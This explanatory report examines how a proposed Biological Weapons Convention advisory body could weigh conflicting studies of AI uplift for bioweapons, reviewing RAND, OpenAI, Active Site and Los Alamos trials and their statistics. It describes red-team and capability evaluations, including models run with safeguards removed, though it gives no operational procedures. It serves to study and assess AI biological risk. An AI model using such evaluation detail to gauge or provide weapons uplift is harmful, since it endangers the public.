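# How a consensus-based biological weapons treaty body could weigh conflicting studies of AI uplift

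## The proposed advisory body and the question it would face

In research on AI and biological weapons, uplift is how much more a person or group can do with an AI system than they could without it, usually with the internet alone. Researchers have tried to measure it in several ways, with differing results. In one 2026 trial, novices (people with little or no training in laboratory biology) who could use AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices who could not. In another 2026 trial, novices did physical laboratory work on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and the researchers found no statistically significant gain from AI.

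Among governments, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have the most formal interest in that disagreement. The treaty prohibits the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons. States signed it on 10 April 1972, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. It has 189 parties, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*.

The convention has no standing scientific body. In the BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of daily reports on the Geneva negotiations, Richard Guthrie notes that the treaty is often called weak because it lacks institutions and formal verification. He also credits it with a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading. Article XII requires the parties to consider relevant new science and technology when they review how the treaty is working.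 They do this at Review Conferences, held every five years, with help from a secretariat, the Implementation Support Unit, which has four full-time posts.

Between those conferences, scientific evidence reaches delegates through working papers, expert panels and side events. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs programme for the August 2026 session included a 45-minute briefing on AI and biological risk, with speakers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The organiser, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, advertised it with the claim that frontier AI is beginning to lower the planning and tacit-knowledge barriers to misuse. The laboratory trial set out to test, roughly, whether AI lowers the barrier of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Delegates had no body of their own to ask for an independent reading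 of the evidence.

### The mechanism in the October 2025 draft

In 2022, the Ninth Review Conference decided to develop a mechanism that would assess relevant science and advise the states parties. It left the design to a working group open to all states parties, which also has to deal with verification, assistance after an attack and several other subjects. The group works by consensus, meaning that it adopts a text only if no participant formally objects. The chair set out a full design in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, dated 1 October 2025. Under this design, the mechanism would only give advice, and the states would continue to decide policy.

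The base of the proposed body would be a Science and Technology Review Group, which would make a first general assessment of the topics the states assigned. Every state party could nominate one expert, so the group might have 189 members. The draft budget covers one four-day meeting a year. BWC meetings in Geneva run for six hours a day, so if all 189 experts came and the group did nothing else, each would have under eight minutes to speak. Many states would probably not send anyone, since Guthrie observed several delegations in August that had only one person available most of the time.

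A smaller Reporting Committee would consider the Review Group's assessment and write a report with findings and recommendations. The draft decision allows "up to 25" members, but the attached terms of reference set the number at 25. The Review Conference would appoint them from a list of state nominees, who could come from universities, research institutes, biological industry and defence organisations. Members of both bodies would serve as individuals, not as representatives of the governments that nominated them. The committee would meet twice a year for three days each time.

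For questions that need specialists, the BWC Working Group's draft adds temporary working groups of at most 15 people and gives each group a narrow assignment and a deadline. These groups look the best suited of the three bodies to judge uplift studies, because that work takes trial statisticians and people who test AI systems as well as microbiologists, and a general committee of 25 may have few of the first two. Outsiders can join only if they are citizens of states parties, which would exclude a scientist with only Israeli citizenship, for example, because Israel has not joined the treaty. The group's chair could still invite other experts from universities or industry to contribute to meetings.

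The mechanism's chairperson would propose a working group on AI, and the proposal would then go through a written silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a state objects before a deadline. The group would also need funding, and its list of members would go through a second silence procedure. One government could therefore block the group at either stage, before it met.

The mechanism's general task would be to monitor and assess scientific developments and report on what they imply for the convention. The draft lists areas for advice, starting with developments that could pose a significant risk, where an assessment of uplift would belong. The next area is developments that could bring significant benefits for the convention, and others concern governance, education and the sharing of new information. An assessment of AI would very likely have to cover both its dangers and its uses,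 such as detecting outbreaks. This is reasonable, but it would take up some of the few days available.

The experts would not be entirely free to choose their subject. The Review Conference, or a special conference, would set broad themes by consensus. Within a theme, the mechanism or any state could propose specific topics, and the annual Meeting of States Parties could assign them. The experts could therefore study AI uplift only under a theme broad enough to include it. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the 2022 decision provided for one such meeting each year from 2023 to 2026. The next Review Conference would have to continue the series for this part of the design to work.

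Under the draft, each body would adopt its texts by consensus while recording any minority views, members would have to disclose conflicts of interest, and deliberations would be closed. These rules would directly affect how the mechanism treats conflicting studies, and its resources would matter as much. The two standing bodies would share ten funded meeting days a year, and the draft decision would add three staff to the secretariat to support the whole mechanism. People with other jobs would therefore have to do most of a careful review of even a dozen uplift studies between meetings.

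### Where the negotiation stands

None of this exists yet. The design is part of a larger draft report, which the states have been converting paragraph by paragraph into agreed text. They mark text accepted in a formal meeting in green and text accepted informally in yellow. The BioWeapons Prevention Project reported that about half of the draft was green when the December 2025 session closed. By the end of the ninth session, on 17–21 August 2026, the secretariat counted 93.5 per cent in green and yellow together. On 27 August the secretariat circulated Rev.7, the version with all the August edits, which is 33 pages long according to the CBW Events document list *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group*.

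The August session settled a long argument about reporting. The October 2025 draft had the Reporting Committee report every year to the Meeting of States Parties. Some delegations wanted timely annual reports, while others wanted only the five-yearly Review Conference to consider them. Pakistan's delegation brokered a compromise under which the Review Group would report annually to the states parties and the Review Conference would receive a compilation covering five years. AI changes so fast that the annual report is plainly more useful than the compilation. But the agreed wording assigns the annual report to the Review Group, where every state has a seat, so a finding on uplift might have to satisfy many more people than the 25 on the committee.

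Delegations also agreed that temporary working groups may exist "for a specific time", accepted a paragraph on the topics the Review Group will discuss, and settled how to replace a committee member who leaves early. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, set aside two harder matters so that the rest could advance: the role of consensus in everything the report would set up, and how far the annual Meeting of States Parties should steer the new bodies. According to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, some delegates in February wanted to delete "by consensus" from the sentence on broad themes because a working group should not tell a Review Conference how to run itself, while others insisted on keeping it. The phrase was still in dispute in August.

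The wording on membership is also unsettled. According to the automatic United Nations transcript of the closing meeting, Spain refused to accept any weakening of the phrase "gender balance". Panama and Uganda argued for a firm reference to geography, because regions face different diseases and a body without experts from those regions would miss them. Earlier in the week, the United States had been the only delegation not to accept a compromise on the paragraph containing this wording. Delegates also asked what should happen to an expert who fails to declare a conflict of interest, but did not find an answer.

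The high percentage of agreed text is less reassuring than it sounds, for two reasons. First, states accept each paragraph *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If they do not, nobody is bound by the parts. Second, the science mechanism is in the same package as much older disputes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), published on 1 September, lists the science mechanism's reporting schedule among the areas of progress and transfer controls among the issues still deeply contested. Some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their sovereign right to refuse exports that might feed a weapons programme. This dispute is unrelated to how experts should read a trial, but either side's position could prevent the creation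 of the body that would do so.

The working group has five negotiating days left, at its tenth session on 7–11 December 2026. The annual Meeting of States Parties, on 14–16 December, will set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, which is due in 2027 and would have to adopt the mechanism. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, told the August session that he remained optimistic but that without an agreement the process risked collapsing and returning to where it stood in 2021. Guthrie heard individual delegates ask whether another forum might work better, and he suggested the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as the obvious candidate.

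Even if the group succeeds, advice would not come quickly. The chair warned in August that some decisions might have to wait for the Eleventh Review Conference, in 2032, unless the group finds a way for the 2027 conference to put them into effect at once. If it does, and the conference is held late in 2027, the first report would probably come around the end of 2028. Under the October 2025 timetable, the Review Group would meet within 90 days of the conference and the Reporting Committee would meet twice in a calendar year. By the end of 2028, the two 2026 trials would be two years old, and the AI systems used in them even older. The mandate would also come up for renewal at the following Review Conference. The United Nations transcript of the fourth August meeting records the chair taking delegates through the paragraph on that review.

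Work on the design continues outside the formal talks. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held two discussions with the secretariat on 20–21 August, one on what a BWC mechanism could learn from other scientific advisory bodies (UNIDIR, 2026).

### How a trial measures uplift

If the mechanism is created and the states ask it about AI, its experts will spend much of their time on results like the two at the start, both of which depend on comparing groups. In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to groups by chance, so that differences in skill or motivation tend to even out and any remaining gap in the results comes from the thing being tested or from luck. In uplift studies, the control group has no AI model but usually keeps the internet, since someone planning harm would have it anyway. The other group gets both. If the control group had no internet, almost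 any AI model would look more useful than it is.

In a hypothetical trial, 100 novices attempt a laboratory task with AI and 100 with only the internet. Thirty of the first group and 20 of the second finish it. The uplift is 10 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5, and reports of trials may use either form. A ratio alone leaves out the starting point. A fourfold improvement can be a rise from 2 per cent to 8 or from 20 per cent to 80, and a government would view the two rather differently.

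If AI made no difference at all, a gap of at least 10 points in either direction would still turn up by luck about 10 times in 100. By convention, most researchers call a result statistically significant only when that figure is below 5 in 100, so this trial would be reported as finding no significant uplift. This means only that the trial could not rule out luck, which is much weaker than showing that AI did not help.

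A confidence interval conveys more. For a difference between two proportions, the usual 95 per cent interval is the observed gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) ≈ 0.10 ± 0.12

The interval therefore runs from about −2 to +22 points. Strictly, the 95 per cent means that if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true uplift. The values inside the interval are reasonably compatible with the data, and they include both a slight disadvantage from using AI and a doubling of the success rate.

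People who read a confidence interval as "there is a 95 per cent chance that the truth lies in here" are describing a credible interval, which comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian researcher starts with a stated prior, a judgement of how plausible each possible value was before the trial, and updates it with the results. If every success rate in each group was equally plausible beforehand, the 95 per cent credible interval in the example also runs from about −2 to +22 points, and the probability that AI helped at least a little is about 95 per cent. The same results therefore support both "no significant uplift" and "AI very probably gave some uplift", and a diplomat who saw only one of those statements would be misled. The second statement depends on the prior, and a sceptic who began by thinking large effects unlikely would end up with a smaller estimate.

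Whether a result is significant also depends on the size of the trial. With 400 people in each group and the same success rates, 30 and 20 per cent, the confidence interval narrows to between 4 and 16 points. Luck alone would produce a gap this large only about once in a thousand trials, so the result is significant. The two invented trials give the same best estimate, but an advisory body that sorted its evidence into studies that found uplift and studies that did not would put them in different categories.

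## Planning experiments by RAND and OpenAI

A planning study is an experiment in which people write a misuse plan, or answer questions about one, and experts score the result. RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, each published one in January 2024, about a week apart. Both tested AI models from 2023, several generations behind those now in use, so the studies are poor evidence about current systems. They are still worth reading closely because people drew opposite conclusions from the same small numbers, and the BWC's experts would face the same difficulty with newer studies.

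### RAND's red teams

RAND's study was a red-team exercise, in which people play the part of an adversary. For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) organised 45 researchers into 15 teams of three. Twelve teams formed the main experiment and worked on four scenarios, in which the attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. For each scenario, RAND randomly assigned one team to use only the internet, one to use the internet and an AI model labelled A, and one to use the internet and a model labelled B. RAND did not name the models, disclosing only that both were available in summer 2023.

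Each team had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per person, to write an operational plan. The researchers tried to give every team a strategist, someone with a biology background, and someone who knew AI models. The participants were therefore not novices, though some lacked detailed knowledge of earlier biological attack plans.

Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first worked separately, then met for two days to hear each other's reasons and scored the plans again. Each plan received one mark for its biology and one for its operations, and the researchers multiplied the two and took the square root. A plan with marks of 5 and 1 scored 2.2, while a plan with 3 and 3 scored 3.0. This is sensible, since an attack needs both parts to work.

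| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with AI averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the teams without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Teams with model A did slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams with model B did somewhat worse, but neither difference was statistically significant.

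Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capability of the models of that time. The comparison between the groups cannot support such a broad claim by itself. They also relied on the chat logs, in which they saw no AI output that gave a team a meaningful advantage, and on the low scores, as no plan counted as satisfactory. The chat logs are relevant evidence, but the low scores are weaker support because the internet-only plans were poor too, which suggests that the task was hard for everyone. Elsewhere in the report, they wrote more cautiously that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

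The three teams outside the main experiment show how much a team's score depended on its members. Two of them had operational experience but very little knowledge of biology or AI, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25 with AI access. The third, whose members knew AI models very well, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. That score is probably a little too high, because the team finished late and its plan skipped the group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team's result also seems to have come more from diligent reading of the scientific literature than from the AI model. Mouton and colleagues judged that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had AI.

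With only four internet-only teams, one unusual team can change the result. In scenario 4, the internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of the exercise, and it received the lowest score of the four. Both AI teams scored higher, but that may be weak evidence that AI helped them.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI tested individuals on shorter and more closely defined tasks. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Researchers randomly assigned 25 people from each group to use the internet alone and the other 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4.

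Each participant completed five written tasks, one for each stage the researchers identified in creating a biological threat. Specialists at the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and based each one on a different agent, so that nobody would learn a complete process. Participants had five hours and typically needed about three. A specialist who did not know which answers came from people with access to AI scored them from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether they contained the key steps) and completeness (whether they contained the necessary detail). A second specialist checked the scores. The researchers also recorded how original the answers were, how long the tasks took and how difficult participants found them.

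On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than those without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The researchers saw no clear effect on originality, time or difficulty.

The study's design means these figures cannot show that AI helps experts more than students. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version, which refused some of them. The students were also older and better educated than the researchers had intended.

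The completeness gains should also be discounted, because some of the gain may be extra text. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 tends to write long answers, while people searching the web do not write down everything they find. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a different weakness in the accuracy scores. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for the later ones, so someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. Walsh also thought that both RAND and OpenAI had overstated their conclusions, because they had measured plans and information on paper but drawn conclusions about creating weapons.

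### Marcus's objection to the statistics

The OpenAI researchers reported that none of the gains was statistically significant. They ran a separate one-sided t-test for each measure, task and group, then corrected for the number of tests. This kind of test compares the difference between two averages with the spread of the scores, and can detect only an improvement.

Correcting for multiple tests reduces the risk of false alarms. If someone runs 50 independent tests of things that have no effect, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, so if OpenAI counted all of them, the significance threshold for each result was 0.1 per cent. The researchers acknowledged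 in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if they had tested only that measure and so had not needed the correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, based his criticism on that footnote. The Bonferroni correction guards against researchers trying many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reporting whichever one happens to be significant. OpenAI's one obvious question from the start was whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. Marcus thought the right analysis was a simple t-test on the combined accuracy scores, which would have given a significant result. He added that a non-significant result from groups of only 25 people was not reassuring.

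His main point is sound. Correcting for 50 separate tests is too severe because the measures came from the same people and overlap a good deal. The correction also suits a safety test poorly, since missing a real effect can do far more harm than a false alarm. OpenAI made that last argument too, and warned readers against relying on statistical significance alone.

Some of Marcus's supporting arguments are weaker. He noted that the share of experts who scored at least 8 out of 10 was higher with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which happens once in 32 tries. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results weren't independent. If chance had put slightly better biologists in the GPT-4 arm, all five results would have leaned the same way. He also stressed that on one task four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, against one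 of the 25 without it, and suggested this could mean a fourfold increase in success. If GPT-4 made no difference, chance would still put at least four of the five high scorers in the GPT-4 arm about one time in six.

OpenAI's caution also has some justification. The researchers listed five outcome measures without naming a main one, and the correction guards against choosing one, such as total accuracy, after seeing the results. This is only a modest point in OpenAI's favour, because accuracy was the most natural choice. The unadjusted test was also one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach. Marcus worked from OpenAI's published figures and its footnote and did not reanalyse the individual scores.

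The words "at most" are wrong in OpenAI's summary that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift". If the experts' gain of 0.88 only just passed the unadjusted test, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 1.9 points, and a gain of 1.9 is not mild on a 10-point scale. "A mild uplift, possibly none and possibly considerable" would have been a fairer description.

A forum post about the study soon left out this nuance in its title, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, although OpenAI had reported gains and the writer noted in the post that the study could not detect small effects. The writer later added Marcus's objection.

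### What 25 people per arm can detect

OpenAI's study was small, which limited its statistical power even with the right test. Power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent, and can calculate in advance how large an effect must be for their study to reach it.

The calculation requires the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The standard error of the difference between two groups' averages is roughly how far that difference tends to fall from its true value by chance. For two groups of n people each, with the same standard deviation, it is σ × √(2/n), or about 0.28σ with 25 people per group.

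For a result to be significant in a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect were exactly that size, luck would push the observed difference below the line half the time, and the power would be only 50 per cent. To raise the power to 80 per cent, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. The two numbers add up to 2.8, which gives:

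smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2/25) × σ ≈ 0.8σ

An effect of 0.8 standard deviations is large. It would mean that the average person with AI did better than almost four-fifths of the people without it. OpenAI's study would probably have missed a much smaller effect.

Suppose the experts' accuracy scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The smallest detectable gain would then be 1.2 points. If GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points, a study of this size would get a significant result only a little more than half the time. With a one-sided test and a correction for 50 comparisons, it would do so about 15 per cent of the time. Under those conditions, one should expect a non-significant result whether or not GPT-4 helps.

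More participants would solve the problem, but halving the effect size quadruples the sample needed. Detecting an effect of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 100 people per arm, and detecting an effect of 0.2 takes about 400. Larger studies in this field also carry a risk that most trials do not, because each participant learns something about creating biological threats. OpenAI kept the number of participants low for that reason. An advisory body that asks for larger planning studies would be asking researchers to teach more people this material.

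RAND's study was smaller still. Three people wrote each plan together, so the comparison has 12 data points, four without AI and eight with it. The scores in the table give a 95 per cent interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of AI. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the observed difference they needed for a significant result, but the true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points to give them an 80 per cent chance of getting one. They also estimated that a difference of 0.22 points would need ten times the sample to become significant. Their scores imply closer to 16 times, or about 190 teams.

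The interval still provides some information. If AI had raised the average plan by 0.8 points, from 3.5 to 4.3, the specialists would still have described it as having multiple flaws. RAND's results are therefore reasonable evidence that the 2023 models did not turn teams like these into competent planners, but very weak evidence about smaller gains.

### How quickly the findings aged

For most of 2024, the more common conclusion among bodies that reviewed the evidence was reassuring. The US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded in January that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon. In December, Aidan Peppin and colleagues quoted the commission in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* and agreed that the publicly available models of the time did not add meaningfully to what the internet offered. They also pointed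 out that researchers had not shown how better information on paper would make an attack more likely.

The tone changed within weeks, when the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published in January, described growing evidence that AI was lowering some barriers to biological and chemical weapons for both novices and experts. According to the report, rapid gains on tests of relevant knowledge made it increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks from the next models.

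OpenAI's position also shifted. Fortune (2025) reported in June that Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk category for biology. OpenAI had published its finding of "at most a mild uplift" 17 months earlier. The company wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that waiting for a biological threat event before deciding on safeguards was unacceptable. Anthropic, another developer, has since run its own planning trials with newer models.

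The two 2024 results are out of date as estimates of what AI can do. An advisory body citing them today would have to identify the models tested, because OpenAI's finding about GPT-4 without tools such as web browsing does not apply to a system that can search the literature and work through a problem for hours.

### RAND's 2025 paper

In 2025, RAND published a paper whose conclusion seems to contradict its earlier study. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued that models released in 2024 could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. In a June working-paper version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey had presented this as a challenge to claims that current models pose minimal risk.

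Brent and McKelvey doubted the assumption that tacit knowledge protects the world from amateurs. If making a weapon takes skills that people can only learn at the bench, a chatbot that supplies text will not help much. They proposed breaking the supposed tacit knowledge into separate abilities, such as acquiring materials and carrying out technical procedures, and asking whether someone could describe each in words. If so, an AI model could describe it too.

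To support this, they examined the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives for a 2011 attack without formal scientific training. They also reviewed past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses. Finally, they talked with three models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance through a demanding virology procedure.

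The Norwegian case is the most vivid part of the argument. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia scientist, reports that Brent and McKelvey regarded the operations the man described as more complex than the laboratory manipulations used in work with animal viruses, though other specialists may dispute that judgement. He learned mostly from online sources, years before chatbots could have helped him. This suggests that persistence and written instructions can take an untrained person a long way, but also that the internet alone was enough, which leaves less for AI to add. One success is also weak evidence of how often people fail, since those who give up rarely leave a record.

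The conversations with the models are stronger evidence, but they address a different question from the 2024 study. Mouton and colleagues tested whether people with AI write better attack plans than people with only the internet. They had randomly assigned teams and a control group, but their result was imprecise. Brent and McKelvey tested whether AI models can give correct guidance. They had no participants or control group, so they could not measure uplift as the term is used here. A model can give accurate instructions and still provide no uplift if a user would have found the same instructions with a search engine.

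The 2024 study also looked at planning an attack with older models, while the 2025 paper looked at newer models' technical guidance for the laboratory. RAND published the first as a research report and the second in a series for expert perspectives on policy issues. Describing the 2025 paper simply as a reversal by RAND would therefore misrepresent both.

Mouton and colleagues disagree with Brent and McKelvey, if at all, about whether an untrained person can carry out accurate instructions. Mouton and colleagues left laboratory work out of their exercise, and Brent and McKelvey inferred their answer from a case involving explosives and from written material. To find out, researchers have to observe untrained people trying to carry out such instructions in a laboratory.

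## Laboratory trials with novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had untrained people work in a laboratory in the largest public trial of its kind. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

The trial included 153 adults from the Boston area, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the newest AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result. About four in five participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not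 a cross-section of the public.

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together the tasks represented the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers kept them physically separate, so nobody carried out the whole procedure. Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

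The researchers named one main outcome in advance, the share of people who completed all three middle tasks, called the core sequence. OpenAI had not done this in its 2024 study. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they learned who was in which group.

Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, were among the trial's funders. Each had a representative on the advisory board, and staff from several AI companies helped with the design. Hong and colleagues reported that the funders had no authority over the design. Preregistration also limits how far anyone could have steered the analysis, but it does less to protect the choice of tasks from influence.

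### What the participants achieved

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points. Two more completions in the AI group would have given it the higher rate, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change such a result.

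The researchers chose the trial's size assuming that 19 per cent of participants would complete the core sequence without AI and 40 per cent with it. Specialists and forecasters in a companion survey predicted 12 and 27 per cent. Far fewer people succeeded, which left the trial with little statistical power. The researchers calculated that it had a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence against a rise to 40 per cent, but it does little to rule out a doubling of the odds.

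This table shows success rates for individual tasks. Hong and colleagues published the rates for growing cells and for the core sequence, and the others are calculated from the ratios and differences they reported.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
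| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Core sequence (the middle three tasks) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Growing cells came closest (p = 0.059), and people with AI succeeded at it about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider (80 per cent against 63) and significant (p = 0.025). This result is only suggestive, because people who stay to the end of a trial are no longer a random sample, the test could detect only an improvement, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

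Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the steps, like the five tasks in Marcus's coin comparison, are not independent. Someone who fails an early step cannot pass the later steps of that task. A statistical model designed for ordered steps put the probability that AI helped people progress at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending on the task.

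### Reading the estimate of 1.4

After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The model treats the effects of AI on the tasks as related but not identical, so results from each task inform the estimates for the others. It also accounts for differences in participants' ability. For a typical task of this kind, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated an 85.5 per cent probability of any improvement.

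The estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It is above 1 even though four people completed the sequence with AI and five without it. Those counts provide very little information, so the estimate depends heavily on the individual tasks, most of which went better with AI. Relying on the tasks is reasonable if AI affects them all in roughly the same way, but less so if one was a special case, and there is some evidence that assembling DNA was.

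For a typical task, the interval runs from AI cutting the success rate by about a quarter, which could happen if confident but wrong advice wastes people's time, to AI raising it to more than two and a half times what it would have been. Mid-2025 models probably gave novices some help with tasks like these, and an effect much above 2.6 times is unlikely. The interval does not support claiming that AI made no difference, or stating as a known figure that it raises success by 40 per cent. Hong and colleagues wrote in their discussion that the upper bound excludes effects above 2.6 times, which is slightly too strong because the statistical model still leaves about a 2.5 per cent chance of a larger one.

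If 6.6 per cent is the true success rate for the core sequence without AI, the interval for that sequence corresponds to between 4.5 and 15.5 per cent with it. Whether a rise to 15 per cent would be tolerable is a question for governments, and more statistics will not answer it. (The number 2.62 is also the top of the confidence interval for the core sequence in the table, but that is a coincidence, and the two intervals measure different things.)

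A credible interval accounts for chance under the model's assumptions, but not for differences between this laboratory and the world outside. The researchers supplied the premises, equipment and materials and simplified some tasks, which probably made success easier. They also barred participants from studying the tasks between sessions and gave them only four hours of training in using AI, which probably made success harder. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

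### The Los Alamos pilot

A smaller experiment at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States points mildly towards uplift. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five used only the internet, and the other five also used OpenAI's o1 model. Each had to get bacteria to make a harmless protein, a routine job that takes about three days.

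Three of the five people with AI succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, the AI group would still have at least three of the four successes by chance about one time in four. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three, but it describes only two successes, one on the first attempt and one on the second.

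Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so the experiment did not measure what people can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues presented it as a pilot, too small for a significant result, and its lessons about method are more useful than its numbers. An early version of the study used a model that accepted video and audio, and the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment did not have. The o1 model seemed to avoid that mistake, but users found that its long answers slowed their work.

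The researchers concluded that uplift studies should give up on formal significance tests and instead record in detail where people succeed and fail. They are right that detailed records can show why an effect is large or small, and ten people are too few to establish its size. But a government that wants to know how much AI adds still needs a control group large enough to measure the difference. The Active Site trial had both a control group and detailed records, so other researchers could later investigate its result.

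### What the transcripts revealed

The AI group did worse on only one task, assembling DNA, which was also where the researchers had expected AI to help most. They had assumed it would raise the success rate from 58.5 to 85.5 per cent, but the actual rates were 18 per cent without AI and 16 per cent with it.

Before doing anything at the bench, a participant in this task has to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to combine and by what method. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported what went wrong at this stage. They were part of a team from RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, that had studied the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the AI models.

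Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 asked for materials. The trial originally recorded 56 of them as asking for the right ones, yet only 12 completed the task. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right, and according to the notebooks, many then used the wrong ones. The gap between 56 and 12 therefore doesn't show that hands-on skill was the main obstacle, since many of those who failed may not have known which DNA to use.

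Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted again, using what each person did in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong pieces, and four had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 per cent, about double the 21 per cent based on the original records.

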